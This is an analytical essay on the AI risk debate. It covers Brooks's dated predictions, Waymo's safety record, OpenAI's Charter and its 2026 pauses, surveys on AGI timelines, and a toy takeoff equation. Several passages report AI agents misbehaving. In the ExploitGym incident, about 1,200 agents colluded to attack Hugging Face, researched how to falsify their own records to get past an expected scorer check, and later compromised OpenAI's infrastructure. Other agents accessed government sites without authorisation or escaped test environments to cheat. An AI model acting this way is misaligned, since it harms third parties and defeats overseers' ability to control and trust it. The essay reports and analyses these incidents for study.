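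In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) surveyed arguments like Shermer's and rejected nearly all of them. Their most useful reply is that safety methods might take longer to develop than the AI itself, in which case even slow progress in AI would leave too little time. They compared waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. They are less convincing on the chain of conditions, where they answered that AI already does harm. This is true but does not show that the later steps are likely.

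### Brooks's predictions and the driverless car

On 1 January 2018, the sceptical roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that they had held up "pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he dropped the long tables and declared several results early.

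| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | His date | Position in mid-2026, by his account |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in five major cities in 2025, aiming for ten in 2026 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
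| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

Brooks's record is good, but the format helps, because a "no earlier than" prediction comes true if the thing is late or never happens. He also grades himself, sometimes generously. He counts large language models as the advance "beyond deep learning", although he describes them as being built from the same kind of network with many more layers. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. His results are strong evidence that machines enter homes and streets slowly, but much weaker evidence about software, which doesn't have to handle physical objects.

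Brooks also predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service that lets riders choose where they are picked up and dropped off before 2032. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, seems to most passengers to have beaten that date. Brooks disagrees because people still help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

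Driving is a good test of the claim that narrow AI can be safer than people. Etzioni had this claim in mind when he complained that gloomy predictions leave out benefits such as fewer car accidents. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. Waymo made the comparison itself and chose which human drivers counted as comparable, though the gap is wide enough that moderate errors in that choice would probably not remove it. But the cars have a support staff, so the figure doesn't measure the safety of the driving software alone.

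It also leaves out failures that hurt nobody. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm, and staff couldn't keep up. Stationary cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. In May 2026 the company withdrew from freeways after several safety incidents. On 11 November California barred its cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

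All this is compatible with a low injury rate. Cars that share software can make the same mistake all over a city at once, while a confused human driver blocks one lane. Waymo could learn from its mistakes because each was minor and the company could take the cars off the road. Pinker's account of safety depends on both conditions. Dafoe and Russell also replied to Etzioni that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not neglecting the benefits of cheap electricity, and that those benefits are no reason to stop studying meltdowns.

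### Reasons to build

People who favored building AI hoped for much more than safer roads. Bostrom himself suggested in 2003 that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) that the expected benefits were too great to delay. He granted that people could do little against a superintelligence that had decided to exterminate them, but he denied that progress in AI was likely to produce one.

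Agar compared two kinds of unsolved problem. Even if nobody in 2016 could make a battery that takes a car 600 kilometres, we could expect one, because battery designers only had to keep doing what they were doing. We have no such reason to expect anyone to bring back a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. Agar thought controlling AI was like the battery problem, because machines would gradually acquire the ability to act in the world. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, could give "Christchurch" as an answer but could not plan a trip there. Agar expected the slow progress from clumsy to sophisticated agents to give people ample protection, and he thought that delaying AI would also delay the solution.

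The comparison is too favorable to AI. Buyers want range, and engineers can measure it as easily in a better battery as in a worse one. But a more capable AI may well be harder to test, particularly if it can tell when people are testing it.

By 2026 the hope that AI would reduce other dangers had become more modest, at least at OpenAI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that extremely capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that society would need defences that work against any pathogen. He also wanted to use models quickly to secure software and critical infrastructure as they get better at hacking. AI helps to create both of these dangers. Using it for defence may be wise once such models exist, but that is a weaker reason for building them than the one Bostrom gave in 2003, which concerned dangers people would face even without AI.

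### OpenAI's promise and its pauses

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, a month before Friend's article. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It justified building AGI by arguing that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI changed society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

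That reasoning encourages a race, and OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a competition with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This was a remarkable promise for a technology company, but it was hard to enforce. OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values and how close it was to building AGI, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI kept citing the clause as evidence of good faith, including in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it also cited a cap on shareholders' returns meant to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophic for profit.

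After making the promise, OpenAI restructured from a nonprofit into a for-profit business. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word "safely" disappeared from the statement during this period. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced that cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The change in wording is weak evidence about how OpenAI behaves.

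Altman's principles of April 2026 neither repeat nor expressly withdraw the 2018 promise to a rival. He wrote instead that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noticed the omission and pointed to OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic, another leading AI company. Investors then valued each company at around $800 billion. The 2018 clause named a condition under which OpenAI would give up the race, whereas the new wording leaves OpenAI free to continue once it judges a problem solved.

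Altman's main safety strategy, which he called iterative deployment, was to release each model, learn from its use and correct the next. He said OpenAI had discovered this approach after worrying needlessly about releasing GPT-2, an early language model. The company's policy rests on the same argument Shermer made, and it was seriously tested in the second half of 2026.

In August OpenAI paused some of its work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and the company was rewriting a safety document that dated mostly from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. In September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and had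 in some cases accessed government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months.

OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Altman joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

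These events partly support Shermer and Agar. Agents became capable gradually, the warnings came before any catastrophe, and OpenAI paused. But the second pause lasted only from 20 September to 1 October, and OpenAI itself decided when the problem was serious and when it was over. Agar had also expected the first sophisticated agents to be friendly, but the ones that alarmed OpenAI were at least disobedient.

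During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a further safeguard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A full safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that the new abilities emerging at each level make it difficult to match the rigour of those industries.

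By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now ran without live internet access. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is close to the red button Shermer had in mind, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

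## Where the positions part, and the evidence since 2018

Whether anyone gives a halt order in time depends on how quickly AI improves and on what it does when nobody is monitoring it. By December 2026, people had some evidence on four of the disputes between those who are alarmed about AI and those who are calm: when general AI will arrive, whether the distinction between narrow and general AI holds up, how fast a takeoff could be, and how well people can control what they build.

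### The date

Friend gave 2047 as the experts' date for AGI, but a large survey that already existed gave a later date. Two forecasts made after his article also gave 2047, which makes the date look more settled among experts than it was when he wrote. It is uncertain which poll Friend relied on, but it can't have been either of those forecasts.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that survey, in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated in 2016 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers the same question in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 people took part. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a different question to AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events.

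| Who answered | Milestone | Year with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines beat people at every task | 2061 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
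| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

Six years that included AlphaZero moved the researchers' date by one year. The next fourteen months, which included ChatGPT, moved it by thirteen.

The 2023 answers are hard to reconcile. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the date for jobs is 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They also found that researchers who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. The survey's 2047 averages the two groups. A single year can also hide a wide spread of answers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a median date of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for an older poll, from 2012 and 2013.

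The 2026 panel's milestone is easier in some ways and harder in others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour, but it must be on sale, and more than half the panel must agree that AGI exists.

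The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80% and, if it happens, gave 2050 as the middle date. Together, these answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by some year between 2050 and 2065. The same rough arithmetic gives about a 20% chance by 2039, which is far too high for anyone to treat the years before the middle date as safe.

Individual forecasters have also changed their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures research group, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. All this supports Yudkowsky's claim that an expert's sense of AGI's distance is poor evidence of when it will arrive. It gives little support to any argument, alarmed or calm, that depends on AGI arriving in a particular decade.

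### Narrow or general

The distinction between ANI and AGI worked well for game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, but language models don't fit it so easily. Engineers first train them to predict the next piece of text, a narrow task that gives them abilities in many fields. Most narrow methods may be dead ends, as Muehlhauser thought, but this one has produced much broader systems.

Experts badly misjudged AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Two years later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was more hopeful, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium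 Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

Software has also advanced quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. When the 2026 panel began its survey on 20 April, the best figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3.1 hours.

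This kind of success doesn't extend to every task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can easily check the answer and open-ended ones where it can't. A computer can tell whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, but nobody can grade a research plan that way. Kelly's picture of uneven artificial minds fits this well, although he did not foresee how much one system would be able to do.

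A system that helps settle a famous conjecture but struggles to plan a research project is hardly narrow, but whether it is general depends on the definition. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects objections to the term, including disputes over what "intelligence" and "generality" mean and over the motives of people who claim AGI is near. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement sets two different thresholds. Its main text requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote requires it to beat the best human performance. AI could reach these thresholds years apart. OpenAI's Charter used a third test, based on economically valuable work, and the strength of its promise to help a rival close to AGI depended on that definition.

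### How fast

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses Good's intelligence explosion as an equation. The rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, the effort rises with its intelligence, and the outcome depends on how the difficulty changes.

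Suppose effort equals intelligence, *I*, and choose units in which intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 1 a year. If difficulty is constant, d*I*/d*t* = *I*, so *I* = eᵗ, which is exponential growth. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel, so d*I*/d*t* = 1 and *I* = 1 + *t*, which is linear growth. If difficulty falls as 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*², so *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after one year.

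| Years | Constant difficulty | Difficulty rises with intelligence | Difficulty falls as its inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.100 | 1.111 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 1.90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 4 | no value |

The second row of figures is worrying because the three cases differ by only about 1% after five weeks, so early measurements could hardly distinguish a straight line from an explosion. Exponential growth also requires difficulty to stay constant. If each doubling of intelligence cut difficulty by only 7%, the equation would still run to infinity, but after about ten years instead of one. If difficulty rose by a similarly small amount, growth would be slower than exponential. Good assumed that difficulty would not get in the way, and Kurzweil's reply to Kelly amounts to the straight-line case.

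Nothing physical becomes infinite, and the equation stops applying when the machine runs short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. Intelligence also has no natural unit. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential case would be a straight line, so "constant difficulty" means little until people agree on a scale. The model shows what the two sides disagree about, but it is a poor forecasting tool.

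Researchers' opinions on an intelligence explosion have hardly changed. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for one was broadly correct, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after matching them at everything. The median estimate for thirty years after was 60% in the 2023 survey. By this measure a hard takeoff is a minority view, though 10% is a high chance for something that would leave so little time to react.

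In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the model behind the equation. In Bostrom's model, a single machine improves itself. Drexler expected many separate AI services, each with a limited job, including the jobs that make up AI research. Progress could then speed up a great deal without any one system having long-term goals of its own, and people could keep deciding which services to build and use. Drexler's account matches the way companies first sold language models more closely than Bostrom's does, but it depends on the services staying within their jobs.

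Evidence from 2026 on AI doing AI research is mixed. The AI Futures forecasters track a milestone they call the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that their forecast dates had moved slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Kapoor and colleagues tested a more demanding task by having frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

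Both results can be right because programming is only part of research. If AI did half of the work instantly and people still did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. The takeoff Good imagined requires AI to take over nearly all of the research, including choosing what to try. The rejected papers suggest that AI had not done this by the time of the test. Kapoor and colleagues say these are first results and plan to repeat the tests with better models, which is wise given how the forecasts about mathematics turned out.

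### Control

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what happened, which they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

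The trouble began with impossible tasks that the test's developers had included by mistake, in which the specified flaw gave no way in. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents, and started leaving messages where the others could find them. About 1,200 agents joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

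The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out a shortcut to the answers, but they believed the scorer would check their records and disqualify any agent that had used it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents did a lot of research on how to alter their own records to get past the check they expected. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified actions, all small in scale.

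Several parts of Bostrom's argument look stronger after this. The agents' goal was a passing score, and they used access to other computers, information and concealment to reach it, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Pinker was right that a clever machine can work out what people mean, but these agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

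There is less support for the idea that such systems try to preserve themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the message board passed its work to a better-resourced successor as its own computing budget ran down. Some agents, including some that already expected disqualification, risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This fits Bostrom's theory, in which survival matters only as a means to other goals. But it makes the picture of a single machine resisting shutdown look dated. It also counts against Drexler's picture, because these were separate systems with limited jobs and they organised themselves within days.

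The incident did not support the last step of Bostrom's argument, in which the first failure is final. The agents gained no lasting advantage, and activity declined after many of their runs ended. OpenAI could study the incident afterwards, much as Pinker would have hoped. But the incident gave less support to his trust in careful engineers, since it happened only because the tasks were broken and the isolation was flawed.

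The investigation has limits. The team examined about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Some communication was missing from the data. OpenAI set the dates under review, which excluded the investigated agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The incident also involved agents working on a hacking test, which is probably where one would most expect hacking.

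The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat. METR wanted companies to log such events and investigate the causes of the worst ones. Those causes are hard to establish. The Decoder's account, written soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, gave the motive as stealing solutions to the test, but a month later Wijk and colleagues concluded that the motive was mostly something else. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, rejects the idea of rogue machines but accepts that they pose risks. "Rogue" is a poor word for agents that were trying to score well, but the problem here was their autonomy, which is where Friend saw the danger.

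Researchers had expected some of this, though not so soon. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 82% thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Of eleven traits, "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Agents that break into another company's systems to get what they need come fairly close to taking such actions, seventeen years before the date in the survey.

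### Doom, optimism and what they leave out

Most AI researchers are on neither side. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress, as 35% would have felt most hopeful with slower progress, 38% with faster progress and 27% with the current pace.

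The probabilities themselves deserve little weight. One group of respondents gave a median chance of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Another group gave a 10% chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second figure should be smaller, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome.

Kapoor and colleagues propose sorting people by two questions instead of one. The first is whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society. The second is whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. Many AI company heads fall in the same quadrant as some of their fiercest critics, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. People in the opposite quadrant treat present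 institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug development, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, so the useful work is to make trials faster without making them less safe.

The map explains why Yudkowsky and the builders could argue so fiercely while agreeing about so much. It is also promotional, since Kapoor and colleagues drew it to announce their new research organisation, which they placed in the favourable corner. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar position a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, rejecting utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi were harsher in *AI as Social Technology*,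 also from the Institute, calling it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. That is unfair to the history, because the core of the argument is Good's and dates from 1965.

A more serious problem with relying on bottlenecks is that, although they slow down hospitals and law firms, they may do little to slow an attack. The agents in July went from their first shared message to breaking into another company in about three days, and no institution adapts in that time. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by advocating resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They call it the most neglected part of managing AI risk.

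Resilience also matters for misuse, which does not fit neatly into a choice between doom and optimism. In 2023, 73% of respondents thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86% thought the same of false information. Neither danger requires a machine with goals of its own. Alignment may even make misuse easier, since a system that does what its user intends will also help a malicious one, unless its designers have made it refuse.

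The effect on jobs depends on what employers do with AI. The surveys told researchers to consider what machines could do and ignore whether anyone would use them, so even an accurate date for AGI would not be enough to predict when people will lose work. AI could succeed by every technical measure and still make a few people rich at the expense of the rest, a prospect that worried 71% of the researchers. People can also be hopeful about AI overall and still fear specific effects. In the 2026 panel, 58% of experts expected a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 42% of the public, yet 68% of the experts expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships.

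Corporate power also affects what outsiders can learn about the other risks. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they needed the company's permission to investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They stood by their findings, but wrote that, while drafting and editing, they had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.
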